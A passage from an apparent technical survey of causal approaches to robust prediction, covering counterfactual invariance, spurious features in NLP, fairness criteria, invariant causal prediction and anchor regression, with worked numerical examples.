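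- **Selection.** A dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating within the dataset.
- **Through the input.** An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers more. Sentiment then really does affect the votes, by way of the text.

In the film example, the input can link genre and rating even without a common cause or selection. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, comedies will have higher ratings among reviews that mention him. His name is a collider because both genre and rating affect whether a review mentions him.

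### Splitting the input into three parts

A complete graph for either example would need nodes for topic, tone, writing quality and much else. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing X into parts based only on their causal relations with Y and Z.

| Part of X | When X causes Y | When Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| X_noZ | Z does not affect it, but it may affect Y | Z does not affect it, but Y may |
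| X_noY | Z may affect it, but it does not affect Y | Y does not affect it, but Z may |
| X_both | Z affects it, and it affects Y | Z and Y both affect it |

In the helpfulness example, X_noZ might include the facts a review gives about sizing, X_noY cheerful filler words, and X_both the amount of detail that enthusiasm adds. Nobody has to locate these parts in the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that, if Z is discrete (for example, "positive" or "negative"), a suitable X_noZ exists, and a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X_noZ alone. Any independence between X_noZ and Z therefore also holds between every invariant predictor and Z.

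The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

```
Y ⊥ X | X_noZ, Z
```

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Given X_noZ and Z, the rest of the input must provide no further information about Y. If enthusiasm leads people to write more useful reviews, the association between sentiment and votes is not purely spurious.

An invariant predictor may have to ignore information that is reliable in every environment. Suppose the input is a single signal that appears only when Y and Z are both 1. The signal guarantees that Y is 1 in every environment, but an invariant predictor cannot use it, because changing Z to 0 would remove the signal and change the prediction. Since the signal is the only input, the best invariant predictor makes the same prediction for every example.

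### Deriving the conditions

We can now derive the independences from the path-blocking rules for causal graphs. Let U be an unrecorded common cause of Y and Z, and let S mark whether a case enters the dataset. Square brackets around S mean we have conditioned on it, since we only see cases that entered.

If the target causes the input, the possible paths between X_noZ and Z are

```
X_noZ ← Y ← U → Z           confounding
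X_noZ ← Y → [S] ← Z         selection
X_noZ ← Y → X_both ← Z      through the input
```

The first two paths are open, and conditioning on Y blocks both. The third is already blocked at the collider X_both. An invariant predictor in an anti-causal task must therefore satisfy

```
f(X) ⊥ Z | Y
```

In the film example, predicted ratings for four-star reviews should have the same distribution for comedies as for romances. This holds whether the association between genre and rating comes from confounding or selection, even if the association is not purely spurious.

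If the input causes the target, and there may be confounding but no selection, the paths are

```
X_noZ → Y ← U → Z
X_noZ → Y ← X_both ← Z
```

Both paths have a collider at Y, which blocks them as long as we do not condition on Y. An invariant predictor must then satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z. In the helpfulness example, positive and negative reviews should have the same distribution of predicted helpfulness. Again, the association need not be purely spurious.

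If the input causes the target, and there may be selection but no confounding, the paths are

```
X_noZ → Y → [S] ← Z
X_noZ → Y ← X_both ← Z
```

Selection opens the first path, and conditioning on Y closes it but opens the second. The condition is therefore f(X) ⊥ Z | Y again, but only if the association is purely spurious, which rules out the second path. If a causal task has both confounding and selection, the graph implies neither f(X) ⊥ Z nor f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, because a path is open whether or not we condition on Y.

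All these derivations assume that nothing else links X_noZ to Z. Suppose book reviewers are more upbeat and also write more about plot. Plot is then associated with sentiment even though sentiment does not affect it, and enforcing independence would discard harmless information about plot. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Other graphs need the same kind of derivation. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives a general method, which uses d-separation to list all the independences that the causal features satisfy and requires the learned features to satisfy them too. If a predictor violates one of these independences, its error will be higher on some distributions that fit the graph than on others.

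### What the wrong condition costs

Suppose an anti-causal dataset has equal numbers of cases with Y = 1 and Y = 0, and Z equals Y in 90% of cases. A perfect classifier outputs 1 for 90% of cases with Z = 1 and 10% of cases with Z = 0, a gap of 80 percentage points. Within each value of Y there is no gap, so the classifier satisfies the condition that fits the graph, independence from Z given Y, but badly violates unconditional independence from Z.

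Forcing the gap of 0.8 down to zero would give the classifier an overall error of at least 40% on this dataset, however good its input. If it outputs 1 for the same share p of both groups, its error rate is at least 0.9 − p in one group and p − 0.1 in the other. The groups are the same size, so the overall error is at least the average of these two bounds, which is 0.4.

The opposite mistake also does harm. Suppose readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or if it is about a book. Half of the reviews are about books, and half of the reviews of each kind are detailed. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative. A predictor that outputs "helpful" exactly when a review is detailed ignores sentiment, and it outputs "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it outputs "helpful" for half of the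 positive ones and all of the negative ones. Penalizing this gap of 0.5 would push the predictor to use sentiment or to ignore detail.

Veitch and colleagues found in experiments that penalising the wrong gap could even make a classifier more sensitive to sentiment words.

### Passing the right condition is not proof

The conditions describe distributions, whereas counterfactual invariance is about each individual case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows the difference with a small model. Each case has a binary Z and a fair coin flip, and a feature equals Z on heads and 1 − Z on tails. The feature equals 1 with probability one half whatever the value of Z, so a predictor that outputs it is independent of Z. But changing Z while keeping the same coin flip would reverse every prediction.

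They prove that no set of independences limits how often a prediction would change if Z changed. Passing an independence check therefore doesn't establish invariance, although failing one rules it out if the graph is right.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable in the input, only a constant predictor is invariant. Models with special structure can be exceptions, and models of real inputs may have such structure. For instance, editing the sentiment of a review can leave its topic unchanged, which would be unlikely in a model chosen at random.

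### The link to fairness

The same conditions appear in research on fairness, where Z is a protected attribute such as race. Demographic parity means f(X) ⊥ Z, equalised odds means f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance to Z. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that the graph determines which group measure matches counterfactual fairness. The match is demographic parity if race affects which crimes the police record but not who commits them, equalised odds if race and the target both affect who enters the data, and calibration, or Y ⊥ Z | f(X), if race and the predictors both affect who enters. These equivalences assume a purely spurious association and no exact cancellations like those in the coin example. The meaning of the counterfactual can also be unclear, since a defendant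 "had he been white" might have had different parents, schools and neighbours.

### Invariance across environments

Often nobody has recorded Z, but the data come from several environments E. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) consider environments that differ in how strongly a hidden common cause links Z and Y. They show that the causal graphs of such problems fall into three families, each with its own invariance. In the table, "features" means what the predictor extracts from X.

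| Graph | Example | Invariance for features that Z does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: Y causes X | Diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs at several clinics | Features ⊥ E given Y |
| Confounded outcome: X causes Y, and Y shares a cause with Z | Predicting helpful reviews across types of product | Features ⊥ E |
| Confounded descendant: X contains causes and effects of Y | Predicting disease from many medical tests at several hospitals | Y ⊥ E given features |

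The retinal example comes from a real system used at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the photographs. Suppose that at every clinic, damaged blood vessels are visible in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it. Suppose also that 10% of patients have the disease at one clinic and 40% at another. The feature then behaves as follows:

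| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage visible, among patients with the disease | 90% | 90% |
| Damage visible, among all patients | 18% | 42% |
| Disease present, among patients with visible damage | 50% | 86% |

A doctor would want the predictor to use this feature. It is independent of the clinic given the disease, but it violates the other two invariances, so a method that enforced either of those would discourage its use.

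The graph also affects what invariance achieves. With a confounded descendant, the same predictor on the invariant features is best in every environment, as in the lung model, where P(Y | X1) stayed fixed while the test changed. In an anti-causal task, the predictor's error changes in a new environment only because the proportions of the target values change. With a confounded outcome, invariance gives no general guarantee, because the common cause may change how the features relate to Y.

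Researchers disagree about which graph to use. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) found four different graphs in work on invariant learning. Much of this work requires the label Y to be independent of the environment E given the features. The paper studies methods that use the label and the spurious feature Z to split the training data into artificial environments. It proves that, when the spurious feature is anti-causal, enforcing this invariance cannot give f(X) ⊥ Z | Y unless the labels occur in the same proportions in every group.

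That requirement can be badly violated in practice. One popular method was tested on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one of the method's two groups, one label was 2.87 times as common as another, while in the other group it was only 0.17 times as common.

### Why Z and E are different

In anti-causal tasks, the conditions for Z and E have the same form, which Veitch and colleagues call essentially a coincidence. E records where a case came from. Z is a property of each case that should not affect the prediction, and a single environment normally contains every value of Z.

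Treating E as if it were Z can be too strict. Suppose E is the website that published a review, and one site's editing tools help people write better reviews. Moving a reviewer to that site would improve the review, so a predictor of quality should change its prediction.

Requiring independence from E in place of Z can be too weak. Suppose staff at both clinics leave the room light on for 90% of patients with the disease, because they see poorly, and for 10% of other patients. The brightness of the photograph is then independent of the clinic (E) given the disease, even though it depends entirely on the lighting (Z). Comparing the clinics can't reveal the spurious association because it is the same at both, but a record of the lighting in each room would.

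### Attributes that matter in part

Some attributes that researchers call spurious do affect the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the word "Titanic" in a film review with "not" in a sentence pair. Replacing "Titanic" with another title usually doesn't change the review's sentiment. But a reader who can't see whether the second sentence contains "not" may be unable to tell whether it contradicts the first.

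They describe the difference with two probabilities. Let x be the presence of a feature and y a label. Y(x) is the label a case would have had with the feature present, and Y(not x) is the label it would have had without it.

```
necessity    PN = P( Y(not x) ≠ y | feature present, Y = y )
sufficiency  PS = P( Y(x) = y     | feature absent,  Y ≠ y )
```

PN is the chance that removing the feature would change the label, and PS is the chance that adding it would produce the label. Both are low for an irrelevant feature such as "Titanic". Negation has a high PN for contradiction but a lower PS. Suppose that, among the non-contradictory pairs without "not", half are entailments (the second sentence follows from the first) and half are neutral. If adding "not" turns every entailment into a contradiction and leaves every neutral pair neutral, its PS is 0.5.

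Word overlap between two sentences can affect whether one entails the other, but it does not determine it. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and replacing "paid" with "liked" in the first sentence would break the entailment. "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words as "The actor paid the doctor" but does not follow.

Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its probability of sufficiency (PS) is below 1. In one of their artificial tasks, a symbol always reverses a yes-or-no label. Adding it to any "no" case changes the label to "yes", so its PS is 1 and the definition counts it as not spurious. But a predictor that answered "yes" whenever it saw the symbol would often be wrong. The distinction is therefore more useful for thinking about a feature than for scoring it.

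A predictor should not be counterfactually invariant to a feature with a high probability of necessity (PN), because its prediction ought to change when the feature does. One alternative is to hold the feature fixed and test cases with different labels, but those cases also differ in other ways. When two sentences share almost all their words but the second does not follow from the first, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time on pairs from MNLI and 56.2% of the time on pairs from HANS, a test set built to catch reliance on overlap. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the lower score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar.

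Common remedies also affect the two kinds of feature differently. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MNLI sentences as an irrelevant feature. Once they had balanced the labels, models trained only on sentences with "!!" did about as well on sentences without it. Models trained on balanced pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, probably because recognising entailment in those pairs takes different knowledge. Erasing information about "!!" from a trained model's internal representations hardly affected its accuracy, while erasing information about overlap sharply reduced its accuracy on the rarer kinds of example.

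Veitch and colleagues nevertheless treated negation as Z in MNLI and required f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This is more defensible than it may seem, because a perfect classifier's output never varies within a label, so it satisfies the condition even if it uses every "not". The condition penalises a classifier that relies on the presence of negation instead of the meaning of the sentence. It can still be too strict for an imperfect classifier, which may reasonably make more mistakes on hard constructions such as double negatives.

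Later work has used the two probabilities in training. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) estimates how likely each feature in a classifier's last layer is to be both necessary and sufficient for the label, and trains the classifier to put more weight on features that score well. An advantage of using the last layer is that a feature there might represent "not good" as a unit.

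### When experts would draw different graphs

The causal graph for sentiment analysis, for example, is disputed. Jin and colleagues class the task as anti-causal, because a reviewer's feelings cause the review. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause in his toy language, but says that the causal arrow in many language tasks could point in either direction, depending on whether we consider the writer's intention or the annotator's reading.

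*Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that both causal directions occur within a single dataset. Some reviewers may list good and bad points and then settle on a rating, while others start with a feeling and write to justify it. To separate the two kinds of review, Lyu, Jin and colleagues use a finding from psychology that quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end.

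They score the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5, then compare the star rating with two summaries: the average of all the scores, and the average of the most extreme score and the last one. For a review with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, the summaries are 3.4 and 1. They conclude that the review led to the rating if the reviewer gave three stars, and that the rating led to the review if the reviewer gave one star.

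| Dataset | Review came first | Rating came first |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 54% | 46% |
| App reviews | 39% | 61% |

These percentages are only suggestive, because nobody asked the reviewers how they decided, and someone could choose a rating first and still weigh every point fairly. But the percentages make it hard to defend a single causal direction for all reviews.

Experts who disagree about the causal direction of a task may still derive the same independence. If one thinks the task is anti-causal and another thinks it is causal with selection and a purely spurious association, both graphs give f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. They need to settle the dispute only if the second expert's graph involves confounding, because that graph gives f(X) ⊥ Z instead. Even then, test data in which Y and Z are independent may help. In such data, any predictor that satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y also satisfies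 f(X) ⊥ Z, so passing the conditional check satisfies both experts.

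## Finding the causes of the target by comparing environments

When experts disagree about a causal graph, data from several environments can sometimes resolve the disagreement. The best-developed methods need candidate causes that are measured variables, such as income, blood pressure or gene activity. Images and text don't come with such variables, so researchers have tried to learn suitable features, for example through invariant risk minimisation.

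*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed invariant causal prediction, now the standard method for tabular data. The method tests whether a set of columns could be the target's complete set of causal parents. If no environment changes the target's own equation, the relation between the target and its parents stays the same across environments, so a set of columns whose relation to the target differs between environments cannot be the complete set.

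### Testing every subset of columns

Suppose each row of the table records which environment it came from. The linear version of the method assumes that some set of columns S* satisfies, in every environment,

```
Y = μ + γ·X_S* + ε,   with ε independent of X_S*
```

where μ, γ and the distribution of ε never change. The causal parents of Y form such a set if the model is linear, nobody intervenes on Y and no hidden variable confounds the relation. The procedure has three steps.

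1. For every subset S of the columns, including the empty set, test whether a regression of Y on S has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
2. Keep each subset that the test does not reject at significance level α, for example 0.05.
3. Return the columns that all the kept subsets share. If the test rejects every subset, return nothing.

Peters and colleagues suggest two tests for the first step. One fits the regression to all environments but one, predicts Y in the remaining environment, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would produce. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

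The analyst doesn't need to know why the environments differ or which columns the differences affect. The analyst can even create environments by splitting one dataset on a variable that Y does not affect. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 US high-school pupils, where Y was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. The test kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of the 13 attributes. For each attribute, they combined the confidence intervals for its coefficient from all the kept subsets. Only two of the combined intervals excluded zero. A higher test score appeared to raise the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree appeared to lower it.

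### Why the answer rarely contains a false cause

Write Ŝ for the set of columns that the procedure returns. The guarantee is

```
P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α
```

The proof relies on S* being one of the subsets that the procedure tests. Its hypothesis is true, so a valid test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever the procedure keeps S*, the columns shared by all the kept subsets must lie inside S*.

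The method needs no correction for multiple testing, even when it runs thousands of tests. Keeping a subset by mistake can only remove columns from the answer, so a column that isn't a cause can enter the answer only if the test rejects S* itself. However, the answer may leave out real causes, and it is often empty.

### The method on the three-variable model

In the lung model, exposure is X1, severity is Y := X1 + NY and the test reading is X2 := Y + N2. In town A, X1, NY and N2 all have variance 1. Town B is the same except that exposure has variance 4. Town C is like town A except that its test instrument is noisier, so N2 has variance 4. The table shows the result of each regression with unlimited data.

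| Columns used | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Variance of Y is 2 |
| X2 | Slope 2/3 | Slope 5/6 | Slope 1/3 |
| X1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 |
| X1 and X2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |

With data from towns A and B only, the test rejects the empty set and {X2} but keeps {X1} and {X1, X2}. X1 is the only variable in both of the sets it keeps, so the procedure correctly returns {X1}.

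But {X1, X2} passed even though X2 is an effect of the disease. Averaging X1 and X2 gives a squared error of 0.5 in both towns, compared with 1 for X1 alone, so anyone looking for the most accurate invariant predictor would choose the average. In town C, its error rises to 1.25. Adding town C's data makes the test reject {X1, X2}, because the best weight on X2 falls from 0.5 to 0.2 there. A predictor that is invariant across the environments in the data may therefore not be invariant across others.

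With only towns A and C, severity has the same distribution in both towns, so the empty set passes and the answer is empty. A change in the test instrument can rule out X2 as a cause, but it provides no evidence that X1 is one.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives a general account of which sets pass. The invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants (variables that Y affects directly or indirectly), provided the environments meet two conditions:

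- **Parents.** For every set that leaves out a parent, the relation to Y must differ between some pair of environments. Towns A and C fail this condition because the empty set passes.
- **Descendants.** The same must hold for every set that contains a descendant. Towns A and B fail this one because {X1, X2} passes.

The condition on parents is enough for the procedure to return exactly the parents, since every invariant set then contains them all. The condition on descendants matters when using one of the kept sets for prediction. Even when both conditions hold, several sets usually pass. For example, adding patients' eye colour to X1 would leave the relation to Y unchanged. The parents can still be identified because they form the smallest invariant set.

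### Gene deletions in yeast

Peters and colleagues also tried the method on a problem where they could check its answers against experiments. The data covered the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The normal samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. They took each gene in turn as the target Y and left out any strain that lacked that gene, because deleting it is an intervention on Y.

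If gene A is a cause of gene B's activity, deleting A should change that activity. To test this on data they had not used to identify A as a cause, the researchers divided the deletion strains into three groups and assessed the evidence for each candidate cause using only the two groups that did not contain its own deletion. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its values in normal yeast.

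At a strict significance threshold, the method made eight predictions that could be checked against the deletions, and six were correct. About 9.2% of all pairs meet the criterion, so eight random guesses would include six or more correct ones about once in 70,000 tries. Several other methods, including two that infer causal graphs and two that rank pairs by correlation, each had at most two correct pairs among their top eight.

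The method's accuracy is impressive, but its coverage is low. Roughly nine million pairs could be checked using the deletions, and the method found almost none of the 800,000 or so that met the criterion, though many of these must be indirect effects, which it doesn't look for. Because the criterion counts indirect effects as successes, meeting it doesn't show that the six genes were direct causes. Accuracy also depended on how well a model was required to fit. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, the number of predictions rose to 21, but only nine were correct.

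### Interventions on the target

Suppose the disease varies more in the second of two environments, so that NY has variance 4 there instead of 1. The residual variance for {X1} then rises from 1 to 4. With enough data, the test rejects {X1} and every other subset, and the procedure returns nothing. This failure is fairly safe, and the rejection of every subset is a warning that the assumptions are wrong.

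If an analyst expects interventions on Y in at most V environments, Peters and colleagues propose relaxing the test to keep any subset that is invariant in all but V of the environments. This protects the true causes from rejection, but more of the other subsets also pass, which tends to shrink the set of variables identified as causes.

### Hidden confounders

The hidden factor H, such as poverty, adds one unit to exposure and another unit directly to severity. The slope of Y on X1 is 1.5 when N1 has variance 1 and 1.2 when it has variance 4, so the test rejects {X1} even though X1 is a cause.

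The procedure then often returns nothing, but it can also return an indirect cause. Suppose towns differ in how often the wind blows from a factory, and that wind affects exposure, while poverty still affects both exposure and severity. If the table includes wind, then {wind} and {wind, exposure} both pass and {exposure} fails, so the procedure returns wind. Peters and colleagues prove that, assuming faithfulness, such mistakes are limited to indirect causes. With unlimited data, the answer never includes an effect of Y.

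A weaker test can handle some hidden confounders. It requires only that Y − γX have the same distribution in every environment for some coefficients γ, and it allows this remainder to depend on X. In the poverty example, γ = 1 leaves H + NY, which has variance 2 whatever the variance of N1. The original guarantee still holds if the environments don't affect H. But ordinary regression gives 1.5 or 1.2 instead of 1, so the analyst has to search over coefficients, which quickly becomes impractical as columns are added.

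Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, avoid this search when the model is linear and each environment adds its own disturbance to the inputs. Their method minimises the largest weighted sum of the errors in the different environments, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. In the poverty example, a coefficient of 1.5 has errors of 1.5 and 2.25 in the two environments, so weights of −1 and 2 give a sum of 3. A coefficient of 1 has an error of 2 in both, so the sum is 2 whatever the weights. Allowing larger negative weights pushes the solution towards coefficients with equal errors, and in this example the solution approaches 1. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient methods find the causal coefficients under conditions that two environments can satisfy, however many columns there are.

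Missing causes also affect prediction. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) show that a column that is not a cause can stand in for an unrecorded cause, and that using it helps or hurts prediction depending on what changes between environments. This may partly explain why predictors restricted to causal columns often do no better than ordinary ones.

### Too few environments and overlapping columns

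With only one environment, the empty set is trivially invariant, so the answer is always empty. With unlimited data, adding an environment never removes a true cause from the answer. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that a separate intervention on every input column is enough to find all the parents, apart from special cases such as fixing a column at its usual average. A single intervention is almost always enough if it is on a parent that is directly affected by all the other parents and affects none of them.

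Variables that carry nearly the same information also lead to empty answers. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine variables, using six continents as environments. The test accepted three subsets. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant mortality rate along with economic and population measures. No variable was in all three, so the intersection was empty.

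Every kept subset contained at least one of the two mortality rates, so if the true set of causes was among those kept, at least one of these rates must be a cause. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call such a group of variables a defining set if none can be dropped without losing this property. The guarantee that a defining set contains at least one cause holds with the same probability, 1 − α, as the original guarantee. The fertility data gave seven defining sets, and the pair of mortality rates was the smallest.

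As a further check, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. Their intervals, designed to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, did so 88% of the time. Intervals from a random forest, an ordinary prediction method that used all nine variables, contained it 61% of the time. The analysis assumes that continents affect fertility only through the measured variables, which they acknowledge is debatable.

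### The cost of searching

A table with p columns has 2ᵖ subsets of columns. With 25 columns, there are more than 33 million, and Wang and colleagues report that exhaustive methods took over half an hour. Each additional column doubles the number of subsets, so a faster computer only postpones the problem.

No algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty in general. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that a simpler task is already NP-hard, namely deciding whether any non-empty subset of variables gives the same non-zero linear predictor in two environments. No algorithm can therefore solve every case of it in polynomial time unless P = NP. More data would not help, because the result holds even when all variances and covariances are known exactly. The faster method of Wang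 and colleagues is consistent with this result because it assumes a particular kind of intervention.

Analysts can discard unpromising columns before testing and limit the size of the subsets. For each yeast gene, Peters and colleagues used a standard prediction method to select ten candidate causes, then tested the 176 subsets of at most three. Such screening is safe only if it retains the true causes. If it does so with probability 1 − α, the overall guarantee falls to 1 − 2α.

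Gu and colleagues suggest replacing the strict choice between keeping and dropping a column with a penalty. They fit one regression to the pooled data and penalise each column's coefficient according to how much including the column could make the predictions vary between environments. With no penalty this gives ordinary least squares, and under suitable conditions a large enough penalty gives the causal coefficients.

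### Curved relationships

The linear version can give wrong answers when the true relationships are curved. In an example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the environments shift the average of X1, and all the noise terms have the same variance:

```
Y  := X1 + 0.5·X1² + NY
X2 := 0.5·X1² − X1 + Y + N2
```

Substituting for Y gives X2 = X1² + NY + N2. The curved term in Y is therefore half of X2 apart from noise, and

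```
Y = X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.5·(NY − N2)
```

The remaining noise is independent of X1 and X2, so {X1, X2} passes the linear test. {X1} fails because the best straight line through a curve changes when X1 shifts. The procedure returns both columns, one of which is an effect of Y. The example depends on a precise match between the equations, but it shows that a linear test can lose the guarantee completely.

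The natural fix is to test directly whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S, without assuming the shape of the relationship between Y and X_S. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six ways to do this. The most reliable overall was fitting a flexible model to the pooled data and checking whether its residuals have the same distribution in every environment. None of the six reliably found the causes when Y had more than two.

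The guarantee is also less certain with nonlinear tests, because it holds only if the test rejects the true set with probability at most α. No useful test of conditional independence achieves this without further assumptions. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs that should have rejected true hypotheses 5% of the time did so 49.3% and 100% of the time. A published α of 0.05 is therefore unreliable unless the analyst has also checked the test on simulated data resembling the real data.

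### Trading invariance against accuracy

Even a correct list of causes may not give the best predictor, because it protects against changes of any size, including changes that will never happen. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise for linear models. An anchor A is a variable that nothing else in the model affects, such as a label for the environment. With X and Y measured as deviations from their averages, the coefficients are

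```
b(γ) = argmin over b of
       E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²]  +  γ × E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]
```

When A labels environments, P_A replaces each residual with the average residual in its environment, and Id − P_A gives the deviation from that average. The first term therefore measures errors within environments, and the second measures how far the average error differs between them. The number γ sets how heavily to penalise those differences. To fit the model, one multiplies the average of every variable in each environment by √γ, leaves the deviations unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

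Setting γ = 1 gives least squares on the original data, and setting γ = 0 ignores differences between environments. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental variables estimate, which economists use to measure causal effects despite hidden confounding. That estimate equals the causal coefficient if A affects Y only through X and has no link to the hidden causes.

An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues has a hidden confounder H and an anchor that is +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half:

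```
X := A + H + NX
Y := X + 2H + NY
```

H, NX and NY are independent, each with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and minimising the objective gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the squared error when a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift.

| γ | Coefficient | Error with no shift | Error with a shift of 2 | Error with a shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 28 |
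| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 5 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 6.06 |
| No limit (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but γ = 5 has a lower error until the shift exceeds about 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the worst-case error over all shifts up to a certain size, which is √γ in this example. Setting γ = 5 therefore gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to about 2.2 in either direction. An analyst who chooses γ is deciding how large a shift the predictor should withstand.

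Anchors may also affect Y or the hidden variables directly, which invariant causal prediction does not allow. The analyst can then no longer recover the causal coefficients, but the guarantee about prediction still holds for shifts in directions that the anchor already produces in the training data. When the anchor is a simple environment label, the penalty responds only to differences in averages. In the lung model, the towns differ in variance, but every variable averages 0 in each town, so changing γ would have no effect.

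### Identifying the whole graph

Invariant causal prediction looks for the parents of a single target and requires the noise in that target to keep the same distribution. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, start from the opposite requirement and obtain the whole graph. They prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify it for arbitrary nonlinear mechanisms, however many variables there are, under these assumptions:

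- The functions in the structural equations are the same in all three environments, and the graph has no cycles.
- There are no hidden common causes and no selection bias.
- The map from the noise terms to the observed variables is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The distributions are faithful to the graph.
- The noise in every variable, including the target, changes enough between environments, and not in certain special patterns.

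The proof compares how the density of the data changes from place to place. Let p⁰ be the density in the base environment and pᵉ the density in auxiliary environment e. For each variable V, compute

```
D_e(V) = ∂/∂V (log p⁰ − log pᵉ)     for e = 1, 2
R(V)   = D_1(V) / D_2(V)
```

Taking the difference removes a term that depends only on the shared mechanisms. If V causes none of the other variables, taking the ratio removes the remaining influence of the mechanisms, so R(V) depends only on V's own noise and is independent of every other variable. If V does cause some of them, R(V) generally depends on the other variables.

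Consider just exposure and severity, with X1 := N1 and Y := X1 + NY. Both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in the base environment. In the first auxiliary environment, the mean of N1 is 2 and the mean of NY is 1. In the second, the means are 0 again, but N1 has variance 1/3 and NY has variance 1/2. Working through the formulas gives

```
R(Y)  = −1/NY
R(X1) = −1/(2·N1 − NY)
```

R(Y) is independent of X1, but R(X1) depends on Y, so Y must be the effect. As in the lung model with normal noise, we could not determine the causal direction using data from the base environment alone. With more variables, we can recover a causal order if we find a variable that has no effects, remove it and repeat.

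Under the same conditions, the three environments also determine counterfactuals. This is consistent with the earlier pair of equations for the test reading, which no experiment can tell apart, because one of them switches abruptly when Y reaches 4 and the smoothness assumption rules that out. The counterfactual result therefore depends on assuming that the real mechanism has no such switch. Montagna and Locatello urge caution about assuming that there are no cycles or hidden common causes, since their results depend heavily on these assumptions.

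Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm only on simulated data, with 3,000 cases per environment. Its error in recovering the causal order, measured from 0 (correct) to 1 (worst possible), was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty. Four established methods did no better than random guessing, but they were designed for a single environment, and data from a single environment cannot identify the simulated models. Montagna and Locatello describe the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory, and leave a practical method for real data to future work.

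## Training neural networks to rely on invariant features

Invariant causal prediction requires input variables that could be causes of the target, which the pixels of an image are not. Changing one pixel in a photo of a cow doesn't change the cow, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation in images happens between the objects shown, not between pixels. The same problem arises with the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model takes as input. A network therefore has to learn features from the raw input before anyone can test whether their relation to the target is stable.

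### Recovering hidden causal variables

The most ambitious approach is to recover the hidden variables that generated the data, such as the position of an object and the direction of the light. Researchers call these variables identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering or rescaling. Hidden variables usually aren't identifiable without extra information.

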